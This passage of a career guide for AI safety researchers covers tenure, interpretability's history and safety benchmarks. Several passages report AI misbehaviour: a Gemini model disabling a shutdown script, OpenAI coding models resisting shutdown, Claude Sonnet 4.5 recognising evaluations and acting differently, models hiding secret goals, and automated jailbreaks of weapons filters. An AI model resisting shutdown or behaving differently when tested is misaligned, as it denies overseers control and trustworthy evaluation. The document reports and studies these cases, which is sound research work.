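Postdocs often arrive with papers from the PhD still under review, work on several projects at once, and can list unpublished manuscripts when they apply for jobs. But a one-year project started during a two-year postdoc will almost never be published by the time the hiring committee meets. A postdoc who wants to work on the shutdown problem needs a strong record from the PhD, a longer contract, or a committee willing to read a manuscript.

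Some postdoc positions are now specifically for safety research. Saxe Lab's *Research Fellow* post, which closed in March 2026, combines deep learning theory with questions such as how well safety fine-tuning works. Carnegie Mellon University's *Postdoctoral Research Opportunity on AI Safety* lasts two years and is part of a programme meant to lead to academic careers.

A better-paid job can be less secure. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* pays $124,200–$156,000, about twice the median for a new postdoc, but the job lasts one year, and any extension depends on performance and funding. Whoever takes it has to start looking for another job almost immediately.

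### A tenure case

The University of Maine judges all its computer scientists by the same criteria in teaching, research and service. Most US universities use these three categories, though research universities give research the most weight. Service includes reviewing papers and organising conferences.

The candidate submits a CV, statements about their work and a few representative papers. The department collects letters from outside experts and votes. The case then usually goes to a committee drawn from the whole college or university, and finally to a dean or provost. By that stage the people deciding may be chemists or historians, and few of them will have read a machine learning paper.

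Explaining the field to these people is part of the department's job. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025), a short memo for senior administrators by Amato, Daescu and colleagues, states that conference papers are on a par with journal articles or preferred to them. It also counts software, datasets and benchmarks as contributions, and notes that PhD students in some areas of computing publish two or three papers in total, while those in others publish several a year. Swarthmore's computer science department sends the memo to the college's tenure committee with each case, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

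The longer guidance recommends about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, and criticises some institutions for asking for far more. Letter writers are supposed to read the work and judge its effect on the field. Amato and colleagues accept four kinds of contribution: building something that was not possible before, demonstrating a phenomenon, improving research methods, and developing theory. Work on the fine-tuning problem can demonstrate a phenomenon, and a good definition of shutdown behaviour would be theory, so the written criteria put neither at a disadvantage.

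It is hard to find people to write tenure letters for safety researchers. Hundreds of language-model researchers can judge a professor's work on fine-tuning, but far fewer academics could say whether a definition of shutdown behaviour is an advance, and some of the best-qualified people work at companies or non-profits. Amato and colleagues "strongly suggest" that universities allow at least some tenure letters from industry and government researchers, which implies that some universities don't. A professor who works on monitoring may have gained access to a frontier model only by writing papers with the lab's staff. Universities generally want letters from people who haven't collaborated closely with the candidate, so the professor's closest contacts at the lab may be ineligible.

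A committee with no safety specialist can also look at where the papers appeared. Amato and colleagues call this useful but not definitive, since prestigious conferences publish some unimportant papers and important ones sometimes appear elsewhere. When there are too many papers for anyone to read properly, committees count them instead. The guidance advises against this and suggests that it may encourage incremental papers and even fraud. Following its advice to value quality over quantity would help someone whose research takes a long time, but Amato and colleagues say that counting has increased despite years of similar advice.

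Safety researchers whose work spans computer science and philosophy face a further problem, because tenure rules often require national or international prominence in a single discipline and they may be moderately well known in two. Amato and colleagues recommend that the department put in writing how it will judge such a case fairly. It would help a new professor to ask for that document on arrival, since it is of little use in year five.

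### Research before and after tenure

If the need for tenure makes professors cautious, their research should become more adventurous once they have it. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues examined this for 12,611 US professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. They linked university staff lists to publication records for the five years before and the five years after tenure.

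Publication rates rose steeply on the tenure track and typically peaked in the year before tenure. They then fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, including computer science, they stayed close to the peak, and most professors published more per year after tenure than before.

The pattern was the same whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after the PhD, so age doesn't explain it. Graduates of similar PhD programmes who moved to Europe or joined US government organisations showed no comparable break.

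Tripodi and colleagues also counted "hit" papers, those among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. Both the number of hits and their share of all papers fell after tenure. They classed a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together. Novel papers became gradually and slightly more common after tenure. A paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel if its author already had tenure, after adjustment for differences between people and subfields. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points.

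About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Nearly all kept at least one old topic. A professor who plans to turn to the shutdown problem after tenure will therefore probably add it to their existing research instead of switching completely.

These results are correlations, and the novelty figures are averages across all disciplines. A measure based on journals also suits computer science poorly. Everyone in the sample got tenure, so the study can't show how many people took a risk before tenure and lost their jobs. Still, the small change fits Myers and Tham's survey, in which longer grants made professors slightly more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Someone who has spent ten years on quick, publishable projects still has students, grants and a reputation in that work after getting tenure.

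### How colleagues affect a new professor's topics

New professors may also drift towards what their colleagues study. Danús, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Gender and the influence of research environment in topic selection*, obtained the names of researchers whom three US chemical engineering departments had offered assistant professorships between 2007 and 2017, including those who declined. A statistical model sorted the abstracts of their papers into topics. The study then compared each person's mix of topics with the department's:

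change = (distance from the department after the offer) − (distance before the offer)

A negative number means the person moved closer. This happened for 60% of those who accepted and 32% of those who declined, although the two groups were about equally close before the offer. The calculation left out papers written with members of the department, so joint papers can't explain the difference.

However, people chose whether to accept, and some may have accepted because they already planned to move towards the department's topics. Chemical engineers may also depend more on local equipment and colleagues than machine learning researchers, who can easily work with someone on another continent. The effect varies, since in a larger sample of five fields, women moved less towards their department's topics where the department had more women, except in physics.

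If something similar happens in machine learning, a professor who is the only safety researcher in a department known for computer vision might end up studying the robustness of image models. A department with several safety researchers could draw new colleagues towards safety in the same way.

### Responsibility for students

Most universities give new professors some start-up money. Once it runs out, the professor's grants have to pay for the lab. The lab's students also need papers and jobs of their own.

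Suppose a professor has four students each spend a year on the shutdown problem, and each student has an independent 33% chance of producing an accepted paper. The professor has an 80% chance of at least one paper, but each student has a 67% chance of ending the year without one. Because the professor's risk is spread over four students, a project that makes sense for the lab may be a bad gamble for the student who carries it out.

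The professor also has reasons to avoid this. Amato and colleagues suggest judging mentoring partly by papers written with students, graduation rates and thesis awards. A student who arrives a year after the professor and takes the median 5.7 years to finish will graduate in the professor's seventh year, after the usual tenure decision. The tenure case therefore depends heavily on what students publish midway through their degrees. If the university denies tenure, those students may have to find a new advisor just before they finish.

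A professor can limit the harm by giving the slow problem to someone who already has about three first-author papers, or by pairing it with a quicker project. Professors could also do the slow work themselves, but teaching and grant applications leave them little uninterrupted time.

### Awards for early-career researchers

An award to an individual professor can pay for work that ordinary grants wouldn't. Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme has an early-career fellowship for postdocs and professors without tenure. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes it as supporting work on hard problems in AI that are "typically hard to fund". It generally makes 15 awards a year, each for a three-year project.

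Earlier awards had shorter terms. Schmidt Sciences (2024) gave 19 early-career fellows, including Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley, up to $300,000 each over two years. Their projects covered alignment, robustness and interpretability, but also climate and economics. The maximum of $150,000 a year would probably cover one or two PhD students, including tuition and overheads. The 2025 round was larger, with 21 early-career and 7 senior fellows sharing $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge.

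Researchers can't apply for the award, because recipients are chosen by closed nomination. A new professor must therefore already be known to the nominators, and the award is more likely to help someone whose career already looks promising than someone who has fallen behind because they worked on a slow problem.

### Does safety work help or hurt an application?

Universities have hired people who work on safety or close to it. Schmidt Sciences' 2024 announcement lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI ethics and safety, as an incoming assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra is joining Boston University. Chan Young Park became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2026, according to the UT Austin iSchool's *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool’s Human-Centered AI Expertise* (2026). Park studies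 how to align language models with the values of different groups of people, a broader sense of alignment than preventing loss of control.

Tenure decisions that depended on safety work are harder to find. According to Schmidt Sciences, Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto has an AI2050 award to put limits on how likely a model is to behave badly in rare cases that testing may miss. This is clearly a safety problem, but Grosse was already an associate professor when he received the award.

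Job advertisements show what departments mean by safety. The first area of interest in Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* is "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", which covers attacks on AI systems, bot detection and security. Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* post is in trustworthy AI and large language models, the University of Georgia wants someone in AI security, and Arizona lists trustworthiness, explainability and fairness among its options. The University of York advertised a post calling for knowledge of both AI and safety analysis, which engineers use to show that software won't cause accidents.

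Someone with papers on the fine-tuning problem could apply for several of these posts with few changes to their application. Work on the monitoring problem fits explainability reasonably well. None of the advertisements describes the shutdown problem.

These few posts all mention safety or something close to it, so they don't show how other AI searches treat a safety candidate. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the interview rates of applicants with similar records but different topics. On this evidence, safety work probably helps an application when the department can also see it as security or trustworthy AI. A candidate who works on shutdown will mostly be competing for general AI posts, and will have to persuade a committee of non-specialists that a new definition is good computer science.

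## Choosing safety topics that mainstream machine learning also rewards

A safety-minded student can choose a topic that more than one kind of employer wants. Someone who studies how to prevent the misuse of language models can apply to universities as a security researcher, to companies as a language-model researcher, and to safety teams as someone who already works on part of the safety problem. If few safety posts are open when they graduate, or if they have come to think the risks are smaller than they feared, their papers still help them get other jobs. The drawback is that this topic may not be the one they think matters most.

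### What each kind of topic pays

These ratings are rough judgements based on how the three kinds of employer hire.

| Thesis topic | University | General industry | Safety team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream (recognising objects in video) | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate: engineering counts, but the subject is distant |
| Safety-adjacent (interpretability) | Strong | Strong if it involves language models | Moderate to strong, depending on the team |
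| Safety-only (the shutdown problem) | Weak | Weak | Moderate: most teams want people who run experiments |

Which row is best depends on how sure the student is about wanting a safety job and finding one open. Let *p* be the probability that both are true at graduation. Then

chance of a good job = *p* × (chance at a safety team) + (1 − *p*) × (chance elsewhere)

With some invented chances, the totals are:

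| Thesis topic | Chance at a safety team | Chance elsewhere | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 20% | 60% | 60% − 40% × *p* |
| Safety-adjacent | 40% | 50% | 50% − 10% × *p* |
| Safety-only | 50% | 20% | 20% + 30% × *p* |

The mainstream topic is best if *p* is below one third, the adjacent topic if it is between one third and three quarters, and the safety-only topic if it is above three quarters. Real probabilities would move these boundaries, but adjacent topics will tend to suit people who are unsure. The calculation leaves out the value of research that reduces the risk, which may be the student's main reason for doing a PhD.

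### Robustness, uncertainty, fairness and evaluation

Much robustness research is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a photograph with a few pixels changed so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers can compare defences easily because they use the same images and the same limit on how much the attacker may change. Real attackers ignore such limits. Someone who wants weapons advice from a chatbot can reword the whole request or spread it over several conversations, and if the model is open, they can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

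According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method that could get past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its public bug bounty combined. It met the goal in October. A student paper that presents one more way to trick a chatbot may still get into a conference, but it is probably worth less to a lab that can find such tricks automatically. A defence that survives automated attacks would be worth more, because safety teams need safeguards that hold up against them.

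Research on uncertainty estimation mostly rewards calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Papers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and report

calibration error = average of |share correct − stated confidence| across the groups

with larger groups counting for more. A model that gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right has no error on this measure, even if the 100 wrong answers are the most dangerous ones. Safety would need a model that recognises the particular cases it can't handle and passes them to a person.

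Some work is useful for safety and also rewarded by mainstream machine learning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which researchers found signals inside a language model that seem to track whether it knows facts about a person or thing. By changing these signals, the researchers could make the model invent an answer it would otherwise have declined to give, or answer "I don't know" to an easy question.

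Fairness research measures and reduces differences in how systems treat groups of people, and several universities hire for it. Some of this work is already safety work, since a medical model that misses a disease in one group can do serious harm. Its connection to loss of control is weaker, because a system can treat everyone equally and still resist shutdown, and the overlap there is mostly in methods. In a project supervised by Nanda and colleagues, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the students had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the unwanted concept from the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. They used this method to prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned, but a fairness researcher might use it to stop a hiring model from relying on gender.

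Language model evaluation is close to the daily work of safety teams. Anthropic's *Alignment* lists evaluation and oversight as one of the alignment team's two main areas, alongside training. Evaluations that many people can run and compare do well at conferences, and such benchmarks can bring a student many citations. Safety teams also need to know whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

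Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers tried to correct for this. They compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being tested with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran, a technique called steering. Misaligned behaviour then returned at a rate of roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction itself could have caused some of it, though they doubt it did. A student could study this on an open model, and the paper would interest both reviewers and safety teams.

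### How interpretability became popular

Students, funders and frontier labs all moved into interpretability within a few years. It is the best example of what can happen to a student who chooses a topic that both safety researchers and mainstream machine learning reward.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, were already studying the insides of language models in 2016. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that these researchers had a popular workshop by 2018 and a track at their main conference by 2020. Also in 2020, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, began using the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image models, to distinguish it from a common method that highlights the most important pixels. The group around him turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers followed, some from outside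 machine learning, because they believed that understanding these models could reduce a threat to humanity's existence.

Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a Cornell Tech professor who found that people about to start PhDs were most excited about this subject, and note that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it. An NLP professor who already studied the insides of language models could appeal to these students and funders without changing much besides what they called their work.

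Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers posted their results on blogs and forums. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. A student who followed that advice would have had little to show a university, so the subject became a good hedge only once its researchers started going to conferences. It now has support in both universities and AI companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a student in the field can hope for references that either kind of employer will trust.

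The NLP researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering known methods. One example is activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes the answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year, although other researchers had used it in 2020. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of how models compute gave deeper insight than earlier work, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Both sides may have a point, but a student's paper may go to reviewers who wrote the earlier work and will notice if it isn't cited.

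Reading that work could also have saved people time. Many NLP studies used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect something in a model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a verb. By 2019, researchers had found that badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. They learned to compare every result with a simple alternative, and some of the newcomers had to work this out again several years later.

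### The labs change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recurring features, ideally ones a person can name. The team tried to make this rewriting more accurate while using fewer features at a time. Their measurements improved, but Nanda and colleagues say they learned little in the first six months about whether the technique could lead to understanding models, because nobody knew how accurate the rewriting needed to be.

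The researchers learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but probes and steering worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and in December 2025 announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and starts with the simplest method that might work, sometimes just reading the model's written reasoning.

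Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

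Both labs are still interested in people who can work with model internals, but they have changed their views on which projects are worth doing. Lindsey argues that safety teams need interpretability more than before. OpenAI has held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

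They could change their minds again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying individual neurons too early. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and many seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate these mixed responses. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, attributes most of the mixing to ordinary design flaws in an early image model. With better designs, he writes, at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret, and people can now understand most neurons even in very large language models. If he is right, the more ambitious kind of interpretability has a future, but sparse autoencoders may have been a detour.

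### What this means halfway through a thesis

A student who started a US PhD in September 2023 might have settled on sparse autoencoders that winter, when they were becoming fashionable. Google DeepMind cut back its work on them in the student's second year and gave up on complete reverse-engineering in the third. Anthropic announced its new priorities in the fourth. At the median pace, the student would graduate around the middle of 2029.

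The student's prospects at universities haven't suffered much, because universities will judge the papers by where they appeared and what experts say about them. General industry employers will see several years of work with language models. To a safety team, the papers' value depends on what they tested. Nanda and colleagues no longer regard more accurate rewriting as a sign of progress, so a thesis made up of such results would be a weak reason to hire the student. They are still keen on sparse autoencoders for uncovering what a model is hiding.

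The student could therefore use the same skills on a different test. A colleague fine-tunes an open model to pursue a secret goal, and the student tries to discover the goal, first by questioning the model and then with a sparse autoencoder. A finding that the autoencoder adds nothing would also be worth knowing. The work could fit into a six-month project.

Students can also use some of the labs' newer tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the tool to find cases where a model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers released their code and trained versions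 for popular open models. The descriptions can be wrong, so a student working on the monitoring problem might measure when they mislead. In a project in Anthropic's training programme, Kola Ayonrinde led the development of a better way to read out the concepts a model uses partway through its reasoning (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), and that code is also public.

Nanda and colleagues are wary of results from very small models, whose quirks may not carry over to frontier models. This puts students with little computing power at a disadvantage, though Nanda and colleagues point out that the simple methods they now recommend need less of it. A student funded by a grant to build better sparse autoencoders may have to treat the new work as a side project until the grant ends.

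### The case for hedging

Skills from adjacent topics transfer to safety problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The investigation required practice in coming up with explanations and testing them, but no special tools. Researchers at another organisation later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted. Such experiments are a publishable way to start working on the shutdown problem, though they don't supply the definition it needs.

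Mainstream work can also give a student credibility. Transformer reports on a paper that compares research into scheming, meaning AI systems secretly working against their developers, with the flawed ape-language studies of 50 years ago. According to the paper, a small, close-knit group of worried researchers may read too much into what models do. Someone whose work has passed review by people who don't share those worries is harder to dismiss. Within safety, MATS discounts experience in adjacent areas less than experience in distant ones.

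Mainstream topics also carry risks, because demand can shift before a student graduates. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited a leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. A student who chose image classification that year because it seemed good for their career would have graduated into a job market focused on language models.

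### The case against

The main danger is that the student drifts towards whatever gets published. Nanda and colleagues admit that they and other interpretability researchers have a strong bias towards fancy, satisfying techniques, even though they work at a company where nobody needs three first-author papers to graduate and get a job. A student faces the same temptation and must also satisfy reviewers who want something new. A simple probe that reliably detects when a model is lying could be very useful for safety, but a reviewer might still consider it unoriginal.

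Adjacent topics also get crowded because they are good for careers. By the time hundreds of people were working on mechanistic interpretability, one more probably added less than the first few had. But *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the number working full time on the pragmatic kind at only 30 to 60. Within the field, Google DeepMind's team similarly says it is much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying sparse autoencoders.

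Another problem is that researchers can relabel their work without changing it. Many NLP researchers began to call their work "mechanistic" after the money and students arrived, and a student can just as easily add a paragraph about safety to a paper they would have written anyway. Critics call it "safetywashing" when general improvements in AI pass for progress on safety. Nanda and colleagues suggest a useful check, which is to ask whether success on your chosen task would really convince you that you were closer to the safety goal.

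Some people think this kind of check does harm. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability by practical results, the work that survives will be whatever beat the simple alternatives, whether or not it helped anyone understand models better. A commenter under Nanda and colleagues' post objects more broadly that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be used. Work on the shutdown problem would probably do badly on such a check, since there is no obvious task to succeed at until someone finds the right definition.

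The case for hedging also assumes that students will move closer to safety once they have the papers and the job. Nobody seems to have measured how many do. A researcher could find out by comparing the thesis abstracts of people in adjacent topics with their papers five or ten years later, though it would be hard to tell who had meant to move. The change at Google DeepMind shows that experienced people can switch, but they already cared about safety and their employer let them. Academics may switch only partly, since most of the professors Tripodi and colleagues studied added topics after tenure but kept some of their old ones.

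## Building safety benchmarks as a route to citations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different people can test different models and compare the results. Benchmarks attract citations because anyone who reports a score has to name the benchmark and normally cites the paper that introduced it. A popular safety benchmark can therefore collect citations from many people with no particular interest in safety. A benchmark paper also takes a student fewer resources to produce than many other kinds of safety paper.

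### From idea to adoption

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, even though larger models do better on most tests.

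A student who wants to build something similar has to choose what to measure, write the questions, have people check the answers, write the scoring code and run some models. Here is a rough budget, with invented but plausible figures:

| Step | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write 800 questions | 15 minutes each | 200 hours |
| Have two people check each one | 5 minutes per check | 133 hours |
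| Run 20 models | 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, at $10 per million | $320 |

That is a little over eight weeks of full-time work and a few hundred dollars of computing, so the project, including the writing, could fit into six months.

Labelling can cost far more when it requires experts. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Megan Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he had to organise training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Tests of dangerous knowledge are also expensive to write. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Nathaniel Li and 55 co-authors, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

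For a published benchmark to be adopted, other research groups have to find it, get the code to work and report scores. If enough do, a company may include the benchmark in the report it publishes with a new model. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 such reports from major developers, so a new one competes with many others.

### How often people cite safety benchmarks

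The best-known safety benchmarks are among the most influential papers of their year. In the March 2026 edition of Paper Digest's rankings, which are based largely on citations, *TruthfulQA* (Lin et al., 2022) ranked first among papers from ACL 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) ranked seventh among papers from ICML 2024.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Authors | Venue |
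| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions about misconceptions | 3 | ACL 2022 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 134 text adventure games that reveal deception and power-seeking | 10 | ICML 2023 |
| HarmBench | 410 harmful behaviours, for comparing attacks on models | 12 | ICML 2024 |
| WMDP | 3,668 questions about dangerous knowledge | 56 | ICML 2024 |

Citation counts depend heavily on the database. In October 2025, the site Awesome LLM Papers listed 269 citations for Lin and colleagues' paper, almost certainly far fewer than a search engine that counts preprints would show.

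These four are famous, so they say little about what a new benchmark can expect. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, made a fairer comparison. They took 31 benchmarks on three subjects: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) and hallucination. They compared these with 382 other papers on the same subjects, all from between November 2022 and November 2024, using a measure called Cliff's delta:

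delta = P(the benchmark paper has more citations) − P(the other paper has more)

The result was 0.13, which means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen benchmark paper had more citations than a randomly chosen other paper about 56% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the other papers had more citations on average, presumably because a few of them were cited extremely often. Benchmarks did better on GitHub, where researchers share code. The benchmark had more stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, about 67% of the time.

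All 413 papers came from curated lists of notable safety research, so the comparison leaves out obscure benchmarks and obscure papers of other kinds. Chu and colleagues think benchmarks would look better against average papers. A few benchmarks are cited extremely often, but the typical one gets about as many citations as other safety papers. For a student choosing between a benchmark and another safety paper of similar quality, the evidence doesn't show a large citation advantage for the benchmark.

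The authors' fame mattered more. The correlation between a benchmark's citations and the h-index of its most prominent author was 0.73. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Well-known researchers may build better benchmarks or get more attention, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, a student who builds a benchmark with an unknown advisor shouldn't expect as many citations as HarmBench got.

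Benchmarks with code that ran were cited more often than those with no accessible code, and students can influence whether their code runs. Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes, so spending a few days testing the installation on someone else's computer could help more than adding another hundred questions.

However, a benchmark can be widely cited without handling harmful material carefully. Only 6% of the benchmarks' repositories included appropriate ethical guidance, although many contained harmful material. Chu and colleagues found that JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, stored 940 successful jailbreak responses, including phishing instructions, as ordinary text without a warning.

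### What happened to the people who built them

Nathaniel Li studied computer science at UC Berkeley and was an early researcher at the Center for AI Safety. Five of the seven papers on his website introduce benchmarks, including WMDP, HarmBench and MACHIAVELLI. This work led to his current job developing tests of dangerous capabilities at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. His website mentions no PhD.

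Stephanie Lin, the first author of TruthfulQA, was at Oxford when it came out. A bibliography under her name lists a 2025 paper on making models robust to attack and a 2026 dataset for training frontier models to decide whose instructions take priority. If both are hers (bibliographic databases sometimes merge people who share a name), she moved from measuring one problem to working on fixes for other problems.

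Both had well-known collaborators, and both benchmarks succeeded. One of the developers whom Megan Li and colleagues interviewed had a more ordinary experience. That developer's team put its benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but never found out whether anyone was using it.

### Conference tracks, prizes and demand from labs

NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmark papers, which was called "Datasets & Benchmarks" until it was renamed "Evaluations & Datasets" in 2026. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers (NeurIPS, 2026), so a student can list one as a NeurIPS paper. It is less clear how hiring committees regard the track.

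The new name came with a broader scope. NeurIPS now treats evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right, and its call for papers covers work on how people test, audit and interpret AI systems. A student who finds that a popular safety test doesn't measure what people think it does can submit that result without building a replacement.

Prizes are rarer. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety and funded by Schmidt Sciences, attracted nearly 100 submissions and gave $250,000 to eight winners in 2025, including three first prizes of $50,000 each. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it and how easy it was to use, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The second criterion reflects a benchmark's value to safety more closely than citation counts do.

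One first prize went to Cybench, which a Stanford law student and a team of computer science students built under three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents stay useful and secure under attack. Invariant Labs built it with ETH Zurich and had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024. A prize like this is a bonus for work that already earned a paper, but it is a poor reason to start a project, because the odds are about one in twelve and the money is split among a team.

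Companies and governments also want safety evaluations, but not necessarily public ones. The industry developers in Megan Li and colleagues' interviews based their own safety decisions on internal tests, records of how people used their products, and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, rather than on published benchmarks. One thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Five interviews can't show how common this is, and the participants worked on subjects like bias and toxicity rather than loss of control. Still, the interviews suggest that a benchmark can gain citations from a company's published results without affecting what the company releases.

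### The "safetywashing" study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. If they measure capability, a developer can raise its scores simply by training a bigger model.

The researchers rescaled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

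| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
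| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

TruthfulQA is the most striking case. In 2021 the largest models did worst on it, but by 2024 the most capable models generally did best. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different models and Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version. Still, a benchmark that seemed to show a danger of larger models had become one on which developers could raise their scores by making models more capable.

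Small choices in scoring can have the same effect. The Brier score, a common way to grade a model's confidence, is roughly

Brier score = (share correct − stated confidence)² + share correct × (1 − share correct)

for a model that always states the same confidence, and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and says 99% is overconfident, but scores 0.05. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

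### How well the finding holds up

With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues used 40% as their upper limit for a "low" correlation, but by a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%. For TruthfulQA, the range is roughly 60% to 90%, so the finding about it is fairly secure. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family are similar.

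A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities, because the most capable model could rank highest and still be dangerously unreliable. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't fix by themselves. That is reasonable advice about where extra work helps most, provided the other problems are fixed before they cause harm.

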